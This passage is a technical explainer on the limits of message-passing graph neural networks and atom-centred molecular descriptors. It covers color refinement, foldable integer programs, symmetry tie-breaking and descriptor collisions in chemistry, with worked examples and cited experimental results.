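Color refinement is an older procedure for checking whether two graphs are the same apart from the numbering of their nodes. It uses colors instead of vectors:

1. Give every node the same color or, if the nodes carry labels, one color per label.
2. In each round, let two nodes keep the same color only if their neighbours have the same colors, each equally often.
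3. Stop when a round splits no color.

In a row of four nodes, for example, the first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbor each, from the two middle nodes, which have two. The second round splits nothing, so the procedure stops with two colors. If two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some color after any round, they are different graphs, but if the numbers match after every round, the graphs may still be different.

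Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that message passing can't separate two graphs that color refinement leaves together. The proof shows that two nodes with the same color always have the same vector:

1. Before the first round, nodes with the same color have the same starting vector.
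2. Suppose the claim holds after some round, and two nodes still share a color after the next. Then they shared a color before, and their neighbours had the same colors, each equally often.
3. The two nodes therefore had the same vector, and so did their neighbours, each equally often.
4. The network computes the new vectors from nothing else, so these are the same too.

Two graphs with the same number of nodes of each color therefore produce the same total and the same answer. This holds for any choice of weights, so the collision comes from the architecture.

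Xu and colleagues proved that a network reaches this limit, separating everything that color refinement separates, if it has enough layers and its combining steps are injective. They also proved that a suitable sum is injective. An average keeps only the proportions in which the vectors occur, as in a transformer that can't tell "10" from "1100", and a maximum keeps only which values occur. If all nodes start with the same vector, a network that averages over each node and its neighbours gives every node the same vector, whatever the edges are.

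The number of layers also affects which graphs a network can separate, because each layer corresponds to one round of color refinement. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) counted 175 different graphs among the 188 molecules in MUTAG. One round of color refinement sorted them into 90 groups, two rounds into 167 and three into 171. A one-layer network therefore cannot tell apart many molecules that a three-layer network can.

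### One ring or two triangles

Suppose six people each have exactly two friends in the group, and a message-passing network has to determine whether any three of them are all friends with each other. The friendships may form a single ring of six, where the answer is no, or two separate triangles, where the answer is yes.

Color refinement starts by giving all six nodes in each graph the same color. Every node has two neighbors of that color, so the first round leaves all the nodes the same color and the procedure stops. The two graphs end with the same colors, so every message-passing network must give them the same answer.

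If a network starts every node at 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, then in both the six-node ring and the two triangles, every node goes from 1 to 3 to 9 and the total goes from 6 to 18 to 54. Other weights would produce different numbers, but they would still be the same for both graphs. The correct triangle counts are 0 for the ring and 2 for the triangles, so a network that gives both graphs the same answer is off by at least 1 on one of them.

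Message passing cannot separate two graphs of the same size if every node in both has the same number of neighbors. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) proves that, at every size of six nodes or more, there are two different graphs that color refinement cannot tell apart.

### What the merged graphs have in common

Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, gave an exact description of the graphs that color refinement merges. It uses trees, which are connected graphs without rings. A placement of a tree in a graph (mathematicians call it a homomorphism) sends each tree node to a graph node, so that neighbours in the tree land on neighbours in the graph. Two tree nodes may land on the same graph node. For graphs without labels, the theorem is:

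color refinement fails to separate two graphs if and only if every tree has the same number of placements in both.

The ring and the triangles pass this test for every tree. The first tree node can go on any of the six graph nodes. Each further tree node must go on a neighbor of the graph node where its parent was placed, which leaves two choices. A tree with k nodes therefore has 6·2^(k−1) placements in either graph.

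The count must include placements that use the same node more than once. A row of four nodes has 48 placements in each graph. In the ring, 12 of these use four different nodes, but in the triangles none do, because a triangle has only three. Counting only placements with four different nodes would wrongly suggest that message passing can separate the two graphs.

Trees appear in the theorem because a node's color records the walks that start there. After one round it reflects the node's neighbours, after two rounds the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. It doesn't record whether a walk has returned to an earlier node, so a walk around a triangle looks the same as a walk along a ring of six. The number of nodes of each color determines how many placements each tree has.

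*Dvorak-Dell-Grohe-Rattan theorem via an asymptotic argument* (2025) gives a short proof of the converse, that graphs with different colours differ in the count for some tree. The simplest case uses stars, which are trees with one centre and n arms. If the centre lands on a node with d neighbours, the arms have dⁿ possible placements. With one arm, the count is 6 both for a graph whose nodes have 3, 1, 1 and 1 neighbours and for one whose nodes have 2, 2, 1 and 1. With two arms, the counts are 12 and 10, and as n grows, the 3ⁿ term outgrows all the others. The full proof applies the same argument to deeper trees.

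No one has to count infinitely many trees, because color refinement settles the question in a time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the graphs. The theorem of Dell and colleagues also includes an older criterion that is useful as a certificate. Let A and B be the graphs' adjacency matrices, which contain a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The graphs collide if and only if there is a matrix X of non-negative numbers, with rows and columns that each add up to 1, such that

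AX = XB.

For the ring and the triangles, all 36 entries of X can be 1/6. Every entry of both products is then 2/6, so anyone can confirm the collision with one multiplication on each side.

### Two rosters that every network confuses

Message passing can fail to separate a planning problem that has a solution from one that has none. Many planning problems in scheduling and transport are written as integer programs. Solving an integer program means finding values for a set of variables that minimize an objective function and satisfy a list of linear constraints, where some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. This can take a very long time, so researchers train graph networks to predict a solution or where a solver should search first. The graph has one node for each variable, one for each constraint, and an edge between each variable and every constraint it appears in.

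Suppose six drivers each work either days (0) or nights (1), and six pairs of drivers each share a van, so one of each pair must work days and the other nights. In the first depot the pairs form a ring:

x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₃ + x₄ = 1, x₄ + x₅ = 1, x₅ + x₆ = 1, x₆ + x₁ = 1.

The roster 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 solves this. In the second depot the pairs form two rings of three:

x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₃ + x₁ = 1, x₄ + x₅ = 1, x₅ + x₆ = 1, x₆ + x₄ = 1.

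Adding the first three equations gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, which no whole numbers satisfy, so the second depot has no valid roster.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, used this pair of problems to prove that message passing can't always tell whether a problem is solvable. In both graphs, each variable occurs in two constraints and each constraint contains two variables. All other details match, so color refinement gives the six variables one color and the six constraints another, and never splits either group. Every message-passing network therefore gives both depots the same answer and is wrong about one of them.

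If a solver uses the network only to decide where to search first, a wrong guess slows the search, but the solver still checks every constraint. If a company uses the network to discard impossible plans, it will either throw away the first depot's valid roster or keep looking for one at the second depot, where none exists. Giving both problems the same answer would do no harm if the variables could be fractions, because setting every driver's variable to ½ would solve both.

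### Foldable problems

Chen, Liu and colleagues call a problem foldable if color refinement finishes with two variables or two constraints sharing a color. Both depots' problems are foldable. The team proved that for any finite set of problems that are not foldable, some message-passing network correctly predicts which have a solution. Some network can also predict the lowest cost, and an optimal solution where one exists, as precisely as required. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find these networks.

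To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 unfoldable problems, of which 460 had a solution, and 1,000 foldable ones, of which 500 did. Each problem had 20 variables and 6 constraints. They trained networks with between 2 and 2,048 numbers per node and measured the errors on the training problems. Training error is a suitable measure here because a network that can't fit its training data is missing information. The error rate on the unfoldable problems fell to zero as the networks grew, but networks of every size failed on the foldable ones.

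The foldable problems were 500 copies of the pair above, placed among 14 other variables that appear in no constraint. Each pair forces one mistake, so the lowest possible error rate was 50%. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often foldable problems cause mistakes in practice.

Repeated colors are common in real problems. For about a quarter of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of integer programs, color refinement produced fewer than half as many colors as nodes. At least that share of the problems is foldable, since a single repeated color is enough to make a problem foldable. If the software adds more details about each variable to the graph, a foldable problem may stop being foldable.

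A foldable problem doesn't always have the same colors as some other problem. For example, suppose a problem has two integer variables of equal cost and the single constraint x₁ + x₂ = 1. The variables share a color, but no different problem has the same colors, so a network can learn that this one has a solution. It still can't output the solution, because it gives variables of the same color the same value, and no integer solution has x₁ = x₂.

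### Interchangeable nodes in one graph

If x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, the equation x₁ + x₂ = 1 has two solutions, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that gives both variables the same output can't produce either solution. Making the network more expressive doesn't help, because the variables are interchangeable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When GNNs Meet Symmetry in ILPs*, prove that every equivariant network has this limitation. Write f(G) for the list of outputs for the nodes of a graph G, and let π be a renumbering that leaves the graph as it was, so πG = G. Equivariance then gives

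f(G) = f(πG) = πf(G).

The list of outputs therefore stays the same when π rearranges it, so any two nodes that π exchanges have equal outputs. This proof has the same form as the earlier one about the words YY and YZ, except that the symmetry is in a single input instead of the training data. The proof applies to any deterministic network that doesn't depend on the numbering of the nodes, including networks much more powerful than message passing.

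An example from Morris and colleagues contains both kinds of failure. The graph consists of a triangle and a separate square. Each of the seven nodes has two neighbors, so they all share a color. A triangle node and a square node differ in structure, and message passing merges them only because it is not expressive enough. The three triangle nodes are interchangeable, so no equivariant network can give them different outputs.

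Giving all three nodes of a triangle the same output is correct if the task is to decide whether each node belongs to a triangle, but wrong if the network has to pick one of the three. Similarly, the integer program x₁ + x₂ = 2 has the solution (1, 1), which treats both variables alike, but every integer solution of x₁ + x₂ = 1 gives them different values, so something has to break the tie.

Symmetry also makes the training data inconsistent. A problem with interchangeable variables has many equivalent best solutions, and the solver that supplies the training answers may return any of them. If a network is trained on (0, 1) for one problem and (1, 0) for an identical one, it minimizes squared error by giving ½ for both variables. *SymILO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the training answers consistent by rearranging each one, during training, into the equivalent solution closest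 to the network's current output. The team reports average improvements of 50.3%, 66.5% and 45.4% over three existing methods. An equivariant network still needs a tie-breaker to give interchangeable variables different values.

### More powerful networks

The simplest way to separate the ring from the triangles is to count triangles in advance and give the network the result. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* proves that counting one well-chosen ring pattern is enough to separate the pairs of graphs it studies. However, the engineer has to know which pattern matters, and large patterns take a long time to count.

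Higher-order networks, which are more general, keep a vector for every pair of nodes, or every group of three or more, and pass messages between these groups. *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding matrix multiplication to a network on pairs lets it separate more graphs than message passing can. The square of an adjacency matrix gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of nodes. Two neighbours in a triangle have one such route, through the third node, while two neighbours in a ring of six have none.

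Memory is the main constraint. A problem with 23,000 variables has 529 million ordered pairs and about 12 trillion ordered triples of variables. Morris and colleagues limited their network to unordered groups for this reason. The network reduced the error on twelve tasks from QM9, a collection of small molecules, by 54% on average, but improved graph classification only slightly. For every group size, there are also different graphs that the corresponding test cannot tell apart. An engineer comparing such guarantees should check which version of the test each one uses, because one common version on groups of k nodes is only as powerful as another on groups of k − 1.

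### Numbers that break ties

Marking a single node separates the ring from the triangles. After one round, the colors in both graphs distinguish the marked node, its two neighbours and the three other nodes. The colors differ after the second round, because each neighbour of the marked node is also connected to one of those three nodes in the ring, but to the marked node's other neighbour in the triangle.

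Chen, Liu and colleagues generalize this by attaching a random number to every node. With probability 1, all the numbers differ, so no two nodes share a color. They prove that for any finite set of problems, foldable or not, and any probability below 1, some network given these numbers correctly predicts which problems have a solution with at least that probability. In their experiment, such networks fitted the foldable problems perfectly.

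A small network's error rate on new problems fell from 28.9% after training on 10 problems to 10.4% after 100 and 2.2% after 1,000. The new problems were again versions of the two depots, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of problem.

The team used the same random numbers for every problem. This makes training easier, but the network works only for problems of one size, and its answer may depend on the order in which the variables are listed. Using new numbers for each problem removes the size limit but makes training harder, because the network has to learn that the particular numbers don't matter.

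Chen, Li and colleagues reduce this burden by numbering only the variables that need it. Their software first finds the orbits, meaning groups of variables that the problem's symmetries can exchange. It then randomly assigns the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on within each orbit, and assigns 0 to every variable without a counterpart. In the 20-variable version of the first depot, the six drivers form one orbit, so there are 6! = 720 ways to number them. Numbering all 20 variables at random would allow about 2.4 billion billion ways, and the network would have to learn to treat them all alike. A refined version uses the same numbers in orbits whose members always move together.

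The researchers compared these methods on problems with a lot of symmetry. The table gives the average number of wrong values among the 50% or 90% of variables for which the network's output was closest to a whole number, measured against the nearest equivalent solution:

| Added to each variable | Item placement, 50% | Item placement, 90% | Steel mill, 50% | Steel mill, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
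| Nothing | 50.6 | 91.1 | 57.7 | 113.9 |
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 15.9 | 80.2 | 34.7 | 80.0 |
| Random position number | 13.4 | 81.6 | 35.2 | 79.8 |
| Number within its orbit | 8.6 | 75.7 | 1.5 | 51.1 |
| Same, with linked orbits | 5.5 | 70.2 | 1.0 | 50.3 |

The item-placement problems have 1,083 variables and the steel-mill problems about 23,000. These are assignment problems, in which most variables are 0 in any solution, so a network could make few errors relative to these totals without having found a good assignment. Orbit numbers clearly helped with the variables the network was surest about, but much less with the rest.

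### Folding the problem instead

In *Folding Mixed-Integer Linear Programs and Reflection Symmetries*, Van der Hulst (2026) instead merges variables of the same color on purpose. If all variables may be fractions, replacing each variable's value in a solution with the average for its color still satisfies every constraint and leaves the objective value unchanged. A solver can therefore keep one variable per color, solve the smaller problem and copy each value back to all variables of that color.

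The method can fail when variables must be whole numbers, as the two depots show. Folding reduces both problems to the same equation, 2y = 1, so y = ½ and the difference between them is lost, as it is in a graph network. Van der Hulst therefore folds whole-number variables only if a check on the coefficients guarantees that a whole-number solution can be recovered. In the simplest case, every square block of coefficients must have determinant 0, 1 or −1. The ring passes this check, but each ring of three fails it because its determinant is 2 or −2.

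The method found something to fold in 208 of 1,065 MIPLIB problems. The better of its two versions affected 107 problems that either it or SCIP, a widely used solver, could solve within an hour. It roughly halved the average time on those 107, but most of the gain came from the hardest problems, and 40 took longer than before. Seven problems became solvable within the hour, while four could no longer be solved in that time.

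Van der Hulst tested a conventional solver, not a neural network. Folding would still reduce the number of interchangeable variables in a network's input, and it also makes orbits easier to find. For one problem with about a million variables, the search for symmetries took 378 seconds without folding and 0.24 seconds after folding, which itself took 6.3 seconds.

| Method | Separates different graphs with the same colors | Lets interchangeable nodes differ | Main cost |
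|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern counts | If the pattern's count differs | No | Someone has to choose the pattern |
| Higher-order network | Many, but never all | No | Memory |
| Random numbers | Yes | Yes | Harder training, and answers that can vary |
| Numbers within orbits | Sometimes | Yes | A search for symmetries |
| Folding | No | No, it merges them | Whole-number variables need an extra check |

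### How often this matters

Zopf objects that examples such as the ring and the triangles hardly ever occur in real data. In 10 of the 11 standard collections in his study, a single round of color refinement identified more than 94% of the graphs that had no exact duplicate, and in 8 it identified all of them. After three rounds, it identified all of them in every collection except MUTAG, where it identified 96%.

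Subramonian and colleagues reached the same conclusion with nine collections, some of which overlap with Zopf's. Three rounds separated all the graphs or nodes that differed in eight of the collections, and nearly all in MUTAG. A classifier that knew only the colors could reach at least 99% accuracy in seven. The exceptions were IMDB-M, where identical graphs with different labels set the limit, and a similar collection, IMDB-B, where the maximum was 88.6%. Trained networks fall well short of perfect accuracy on these collections, so something other than collisions must be limiting them.

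The objection is convincing for classifying whole graphs like these, because real graphs are usually irregular and labels such as atom type separate many nodes before the first round. But the collections contain only the graphs researchers happened to gather, and Subramonian and colleagues warn that these collections are poor tests of harder tasks such as counting triangles.

The counts also don't measure how many nodes are interchangeable. Chen, Li and colleagues put the share of MIPLIB problems with some symmetry at about 32%, and van der Hulst cites a newer figure of at least 47%, which includes symmetries that reverse a variable's range, such as exchanging 0 and 1. Planning problems often contain identical trucks, bins or machines. A problem can have colors unlike those of any other problem in the library and still contain 50 identical trucks. A collection in which color refinement identifies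 every graph may therefore contain many nodes that a network can't tell apart.

The 32% figure isn't an error rate, because interchangeable variables force a mistake only if the network has to output a solution and every acceptable solution gives some of them different values. For questions about a whole problem, such as whether it has a solution, mistakes are forced only when two problems collide, and none of these studies measured how often that happens in MIPLIB. The evidence so far suggests that interchangeable nodes are common in planning problems and that collisions between whole graphs are rare, at least among graphs that weren't chosen because they collide.

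### Finding the collisions of a given graph

An engineer can check a particular input as follows:

1. Build the graph exactly as the deployed software does, with every label and coefficient.
2. Run color refinement to the end and note the number of rounds. A network with fewer layers may merge more than the final colors suggest.
3. If every node has its own color, no different graph has the same colors. Matching the nodes of two such graphs by color also matches their neighbours, so the graphs are the same.
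4. If colors repeat, use symmetry software such as Bliss to find the orbits. Nodes in one orbit need a tie-breaker if their outputs have to differ. Nodes that share a color but not an orbit need a more powerful network or a tie-breaker.
5. To find a graph that collides with this one, look for two edges, a–b and c–d, where a has the same color as c, and b the same color as d. Replace them with a–d and c–b, provided that neither edge exists already. If edges carry coefficients, the two must match.

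The exchange in step 5 gives each of the four nodes a new neighbor with the same color as the old one, so the colors don't change and message passing cannot tell the two graphs apart. In a ring with nodes numbered 1 to 6, replacing the edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 3–1 and 6–4 produces the two triangles. A program can try many such exchanges, discard those that only renumber the graph, and use an exact solver to check whether the correct answer has changed.

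## Molecules that share the same descriptors

The graphs in the previous section record which nodes share an edge but not where the nodes are. A model that predicts a molecule's energy also needs the positions of its atoms, and its architecture may be unable to tell some different sets of positions apart.

Calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics is slow, so chemists train models on a sample of these calculations to estimate the energy of new arrangements. Raw coordinates make a poor input because shifting or turning the molecule, or listing its atoms in a different order, changes the coordinates but not the energy. Many models therefore use a descriptor, a list of numbers that none of these changes affects. Musil, Grisafi and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-inspired structural representations for molecules and materials*, add that a descriptor should change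 smoothly as the atoms move and should be complete, meaning that arrangements that really differ always have different descriptors. The most widely used descriptors are not complete.

### Counting the shapes around an atom

A typical model takes each atom in turn as a centre, describes the neighbours within a fixed distance, estimates an energy contribution from that description, and adds up the contributions of all atoms. The descriptor counts the shapes that the centre forms with a certain number of neighbours at a time:

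| Neighbours in each cluster | Shape they form with the centre | Usual name | Common version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A line | Two-body | List of distances |
| 2 | A triangle | Three-body | Power spectrum (SOAP) |
| 3 | A tetrahedron | Four-body | Bispectrum (SNAP) |
| 4 | A shape with five corners | Five-body | Trispectrum |

Larger clusters of atoms take more computation, so designers usually stop at triangles or tetrahedra. A descriptor built from triangles records how many there are of each size and shape, but not which ones share an atom.

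Two different arrangements of neighbours can give the same bag of triangles. In one example, four identical atoms lie on a circle around the central atom, at north, west, north-west and south-east. If the northern atom moves to south, its angle with the western atom is still 90°. Its angle with the north-western atom rises from 45° to 135°, while its angle with the south-eastern atom falls from 135° to 45°. The six pairs of neighbours therefore make angles of 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135° and 180° at the centre in both arrangements. Since all the neighbours are equally far from the centre, the triangles match as well.

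The arrangements still differ. Three atoms fit within a quarter of the circle when the fourth atom is at north, but no quarter contains more than two when it is at south. Whatever its weights, a model that receives only the triangles around the central atom must give that atom the same energy contribution in both cases.

Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues used this pair in *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (2020) to refute a common belief that triangles identify an atom's surroundings. They also showed that triangles are always enough when the atom has three or fewer neighbours. With more neighbours, triangles are still enough if the neighbours are all at different distances or all different elements, because one can then work out which triangles share an atom. Nine numbers describe the arrangement of four neighbours, apart from rotation, but the colliding pairs form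 a family with only seven free parameters, so an arrangement belongs to such a pair only if it meets two separate conditions exactly.

Descriptors based on tetrahedra can distinguish these pairs but not some others. One example has two identical, lopsided triangles of atoms, one above the centre and one below, with one of them twisted around the vertical axis. A seventh atom sits on the axis, either above the centre or the same distance below it. The two positions give different arrangements with the same tetrahedra.

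### The methane experiment

Pozdnyakov and colleagues used methane, which has one carbon and four hydrogen atoms, to measure the effect on learning. They began with distorted molecules that belong to colliding pairs or lie close to them. A model that used only the triangles around the carbon atom had a typical error of 12 kcal/mol, whereas chemists commonly aim for less than 1. Adding the triangles around the hydrogen atoms cut the error to 0.027 kcal/mol. A model that used tetrahedra around only the carbon atom had an error of 0.011 kcal/mol.

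For a second test, the researchers generated molecules by placing four hydrogen atoms at random in a cube around a carbon atom, instead of choosing molecules for their collisions. They discarded any molecule with two atoms less than 0.5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). They calculated the energies of about 3 million molecules, no two of which formed an exact pair, and trained neural networks on larger and larger parts of this collection, with descriptors centred on every atom, including the hydrogens.

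With triangles, the error almost stopped falling once the training set was large. With tetrahedra, the error fell to about 0.5 kcal/mol on the full set, 40% lower than with triangles. The researchers checked that neither the resolution of the triangle descriptor nor the size of the network explained the difference. But on small training sets, the triangle model was sometimes more accurate because it had fewer inputs to learn from.

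### Why near-collisions do harm

The least possible error on the random molecules was zero, since every molecule had its own descriptors. But molecules with nearly identical descriptors can still be hard to learn. If one atom in the north arrangement moves slightly, its descriptor differs only slightly from that of the south arrangement, while the energies may still be far apart. To predict both energies correctly, a network has to change its output steeply over a tiny change in its input, and it needs a lot of data to learn that.

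An engineer can look for near-collisions by measuring the distance between two arrangements with both the triangle descriptor and the tetrahedron descriptor. If the triangle distance is small and the tetrahedron distance is large, the triangle descriptor barely distinguishes the two arrangements. Pozdnyakov and colleagues did this for a collection of silicon structures. When the descriptor covered only neighbours within 2.8 ångströms, the tetrahedron distance was almost 30 times the triangle distance for some pairs. With a radius of 5 ångströms, the tetrahedron distance was at most about twice the triangle distance.

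The near-collisions had little effect on the silicon models. Tetrahedra gave slightly more accurate energies with the shorter radius and slightly less accurate ones with the longer radius. Near-collisions may matter only when a model is already very accurate, as in the methane test.

A complete descriptor distinguishes any two different molecules, but *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) points out that their descriptors may still differ only slightly. The paper therefore looks for networks in which the distance between two outputs is always at least a fixed fraction, and at most a fixed multiple, of the distance between the inputs.

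### Left- and right-handed molecules

A descriptor built only from distances and angles gives a molecule and its mirror image the same values, just as a left and a right glove have the same distances between fingertips and the same angles between fingers. This is correct for energy, because an isolated molecule and its mirror image have the same energy.

Treating mirror-image molecules as identical can be badly wrong when predicting the effects of drugs. Dextromethorphan is a common cough medicine, and its mirror image, levomethorphan, is an opioid. A model that screens drugs for opioid effects using only distances and angles within the molecule must give both the same answer. The two drugs act differently because the body's receptors are also handed. If the model receives the positions of the drug and the receptor together, the distances between drug and receptor differ for the two drugs,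 so even a descriptor that does not encode handedness can separate them.

To separate the drugs on their own, a descriptor needs a term that changes sign under reflection. The standard one is the triple product. For three neighbours at positions u, v and w relative to the centre, it is

(u × v) · w,

the volume of the box that the three vectors span, with a plus or minus sign. For u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 2, 0) and w = (0, 0, 3), it is 6. Reflecting w to (0, 0, −3) changes it to −6, although all the lengths and angles stay the same. As Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds*, explain, rotation leaves this number unchanged, so it adds handedness without making the descriptor depend on which way the molecule faces.

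The term needs three neighbours. A triangle descriptor can't include it, because a triangle can be rotated in space onto its mirror image. Exchanging u and v also reverses the term's sign, so something must fix their order, such as different elements or different distances. If two of the neighbours are interchangeable, the tetrahedron is its own mirror image and the term's sign carries no information.

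Some mirror images still share the same descriptors, even when the tetrahedra have signs. Pozdnyakov and colleagues give the example of three atoms spaced unevenly on a circle around the centre, with a fourth directly above or below the centre. The two arrangements are mirror images, but each tetrahedron is its own mirror image, so the signs don't distinguish them.

Designers of energy models often leave out terms that change sign under reflection. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that some do so to save computation, which may limit what the model can express, while others let the model respond to reflection and learn that the energy doesn't change. An engineer should therefore run the random-weights test described earlier on a handed molecule and its mirror image before reusing an energy model for drugs.

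### Arrangements that agree on every seven neighbours

Until recently, counting clusters of four neighbours separated every known pair. Domina and Ceriotti (2026), in *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors*, found pairs for which even clusters of seven are not enough. The atoms in their main examples occupy some of the evenly spaced sites on a ring around a central atom:

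| Sites on the ring | Occupied sites | The two arrangements agree on clusters of up to |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 3 neighbours |
| 36 | 18 | 4 neighbours |
| 154 | 54 | 5 neighbours |
| 462 | 161 | 6 neighbours |
| 20,790 | 9,912 | 7 neighbours |

The three largest pairs share one construction. For the ring of 154 sites, it works as follows:

1. Number the sites from 0 to 153. Since 154 = 2 × 7 × 11, each site has its own combination of remainders after division by 2, by 7 and by 11.
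2. Choose three sites on a small ring of seven and three on a small ring of eleven, so that neither pattern is a rotated copy of its own mirror image. On the ring of seven, for example, the gaps can be 1, 2 and 4 steps.
3. Put an atom on an even-numbered site if its remainder after division by 7 belongs to the first small pattern. Put one on an odd-numbered site if its remainder after division by 11 belongs to the second. This fills 33 even sites and 21 odd ones.
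4. To make the partner, reverse the seven-site pattern and keep the other as it was.

Turning the flat ring over reverses both small patterns, but it gives the same arrangement because it is only a rotation in space. The partners differ in the direction of one pattern relative to the other. A cluster can show this difference only if it contains enough atoms to fix both directions. Each pattern needs three atoms for that, so clusters of five can't separate the pair and clusters of six can. In the largest pair, each pattern needs four, so the arrangements first differ in clusters of eight. That ring contains about 1.86 × 10²⁴ clusters of seven, too many to count, so Domina and Ceriotti use this argument to prove that these match in the two arrangements. They also show that the construction can't go beyond clusters of nine.

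Copying the pattern onto two parallel rings gives three-dimensional pairs that agree up to the same cluster size, even with terms for handedness. Domina and Ceriotti also describe smaller pairs, of 13 to 26 neighbours, that don't come from rings. The two structures in the 13-neighbour pair differ only in the position of one atom, which is on opposite sides of the centre. These smaller pairs agree on clusters of four or five neighbours if the descriptor ignores reflection, but terms for handedness separate them at clusters of three or four.

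### From music to molecules

The two smallest rings come from music theory. Musicians can arrange the twelve notes of the octave in a circle, with the C major chord at sites 0, 4 and 7. Rotating the pattern moves the chord to another key, and a suitable reflection turns C major into C minor. Theorists have long collected sets of notes that contain the same intervals but cannot be rotated or reflected into each other. The 18-site pair dates from 1999. In 2011 Mandereau and colleagues published the 36-site pair as two sets of notes in which every four-note pattern occurs equally often in both.

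Crystallographers found a simpler version of this problem much earlier. The pattern that X-rays make after passing through a crystal depends on the vectors between pairs of atoms, and different crystals can have the same set of vectors. Patterson named such structures "homometric" in 1939.

Domina and Ceriotti found the connection with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They gave the models a summary of the literature on descriptors and pursued several lines of inquiry over many exchanges. The models found the work on music and identified it as addressing the same problem. The researchers checked the results by hand and with code the models wrote.

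The researchers also had the models run 32 searches without supervision, half of them with internet access, and told them to ignore anything published after 2019. Most of the results were versions of the four-neighbour pairs above. No pair the searches found matched on clusters of more than three neighbours, and no search found the 2020 pair that tetrahedra cannot tell apart even with signs. The 2020 paper was almost certainly in the models' training data, so the searches are weak evidence of what the models could have discovered in 2019. The searches do suggest that the researchers' questions contributed a lot to the stronger results.

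### Limited angular detail

These counts are for a descriptor that records every angle exactly. Real software describes the directions of neighbours with wave-like functions and keeps only those whose number of waves in a full turn, usually written l, is at most some limit. Domina and Ceriotti show that, with such a limit, collisions exist for clusters of any size.

Suppose a molecule has 9 evenly spaced atoms on one ring around a vertical axis and 10 on another ring, at a different distance from the centre and turned by some angle relative to the first. A wave that repeats m times around the axis sums to zero over the ring of nine unless m is a multiple of 9, and over the ring of ten unless m is a multiple of 10. A descriptor that stays the same when the whole molecule rotates can depend on the angle between the rings only if it combines waves whose m values add up to a nonzero total on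 one ring and to the negative of that total on the other. The smallest total that both rings can reach is 90.

A descriptor that combines up to ν neighbours, each with at most l waves, can reach a total of ν·l. Two rings of q₁ and q₂ atoms, where the two numbers have no common factor, therefore have the same descriptor at every angle whenever

q₁q₂ > ν·l.

With clusters of eight and l = 10, the limit is 80, which is below 90. Turning one ring by 2° then leaves the descriptor unchanged, although the arrangement repeats only every 4°. Consecutive numbers have no common factor greater than 1, so for any limits there are two rings of N and N + 1 atoms with different arrangements that share a descriptor. The triangle descriptor in the large methane test had l = 9, so it would fail to distinguish some arrangements of rings of four and five atoms, since 20 is more than 2 × 9.

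A finer descriptor can separate any particular pair of this kind, but it still cannot separate some larger pair. Hordan, Derksen and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of counter-rotating polygons to prove a general limit in *Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds*. A model that computes only polynomials unaffected by rotation and relabelling needs a degree of at least n²/4 − 1 to separate all arrangements of n points, which is 99 for 20 atoms. They also prove that a degree proportional to n² is sufficient, which gives the first explicit guarantee of completeness for MACE and Tensor Field Networks, two well-known equivariant designs.

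### How much this matters in practice

Domina and Ceriotti accept that their largest examples look nothing like real chemistry. For a fixed number of neighbours, random positions have zero probability of producing an exact collision of the triangle descriptor. A moving molecule almost never reaches an exact collision either, but it may pass close to one.

Descriptors centred on other atoms often supply the missing information. In the four-neighbour pairs, the triangles around at least one of the neighbours always differ, which is why adding descriptors centred on the hydrogen atoms helped so much with methane. Message passing, as in the previous section, can carry this information to the central atom. Domina and Ceriotti note that different structures whose descriptors match around every atom are known only for models that use distances alone.

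This remedy is less reliable for a property of a single atom, such as a carbon atom's magnetic resonance signal, because a model that predicts the signal from that atom's own triangles doesn't use the other viewpoints. Adding up atomic contributions can also fail, even when all the structures are distinguishable. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe four arrangements, each with its own set of distance lists, whose predicted total energies depend on only three different atomic contributions. A model can't in general match four energies by adjusting three numbers.

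According to Domina and Ceriotti, the methane experiment is still the most direct evidence that collisions do harm in a realistic task, and it used a very large number of molecules with very high energies. They say that in more complicated materials it is hard to tell whether a simple model does poorly because of collisions or for other reasons. The evidence therefore supports checking for collisions when a model has to be very accurate, predicts properties of single atoms or handles strongly distorted molecules, but it doesn't show that collisions cause much error in ordinary use.

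### Complete descriptors and other inputs

A descriptor can avoid these collisions by keeping measurements of the same atom together. Nigam, Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, use each pair of neighbours, together with the centre, as a frame of reference and record where all the other atoms lie relative to it. They then add up the results for all pairs. A nonlinear step must come before the addition, because otherwise the sum is the same as the tetrahedron descriptor.

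They tested the method on clusters of eight boron atoms, in pairs that tetrahedra around the central atom can't separate. The errors below are fractions of the natural spread in the data, so an error of 1 in the last column means that the model learned nothing about the difference within a pair:

| Input | Error in a pair's average energy | Error in the difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedra | 0.168 | 1.00 |
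| Clusters of all seven neighbours | 0.100 | 0.431 |
| Frames, added up without a nonlinear step | 0.385 | 1.00 |
| Frames, with a nonlinear step first | 0.017 | 0.199 |

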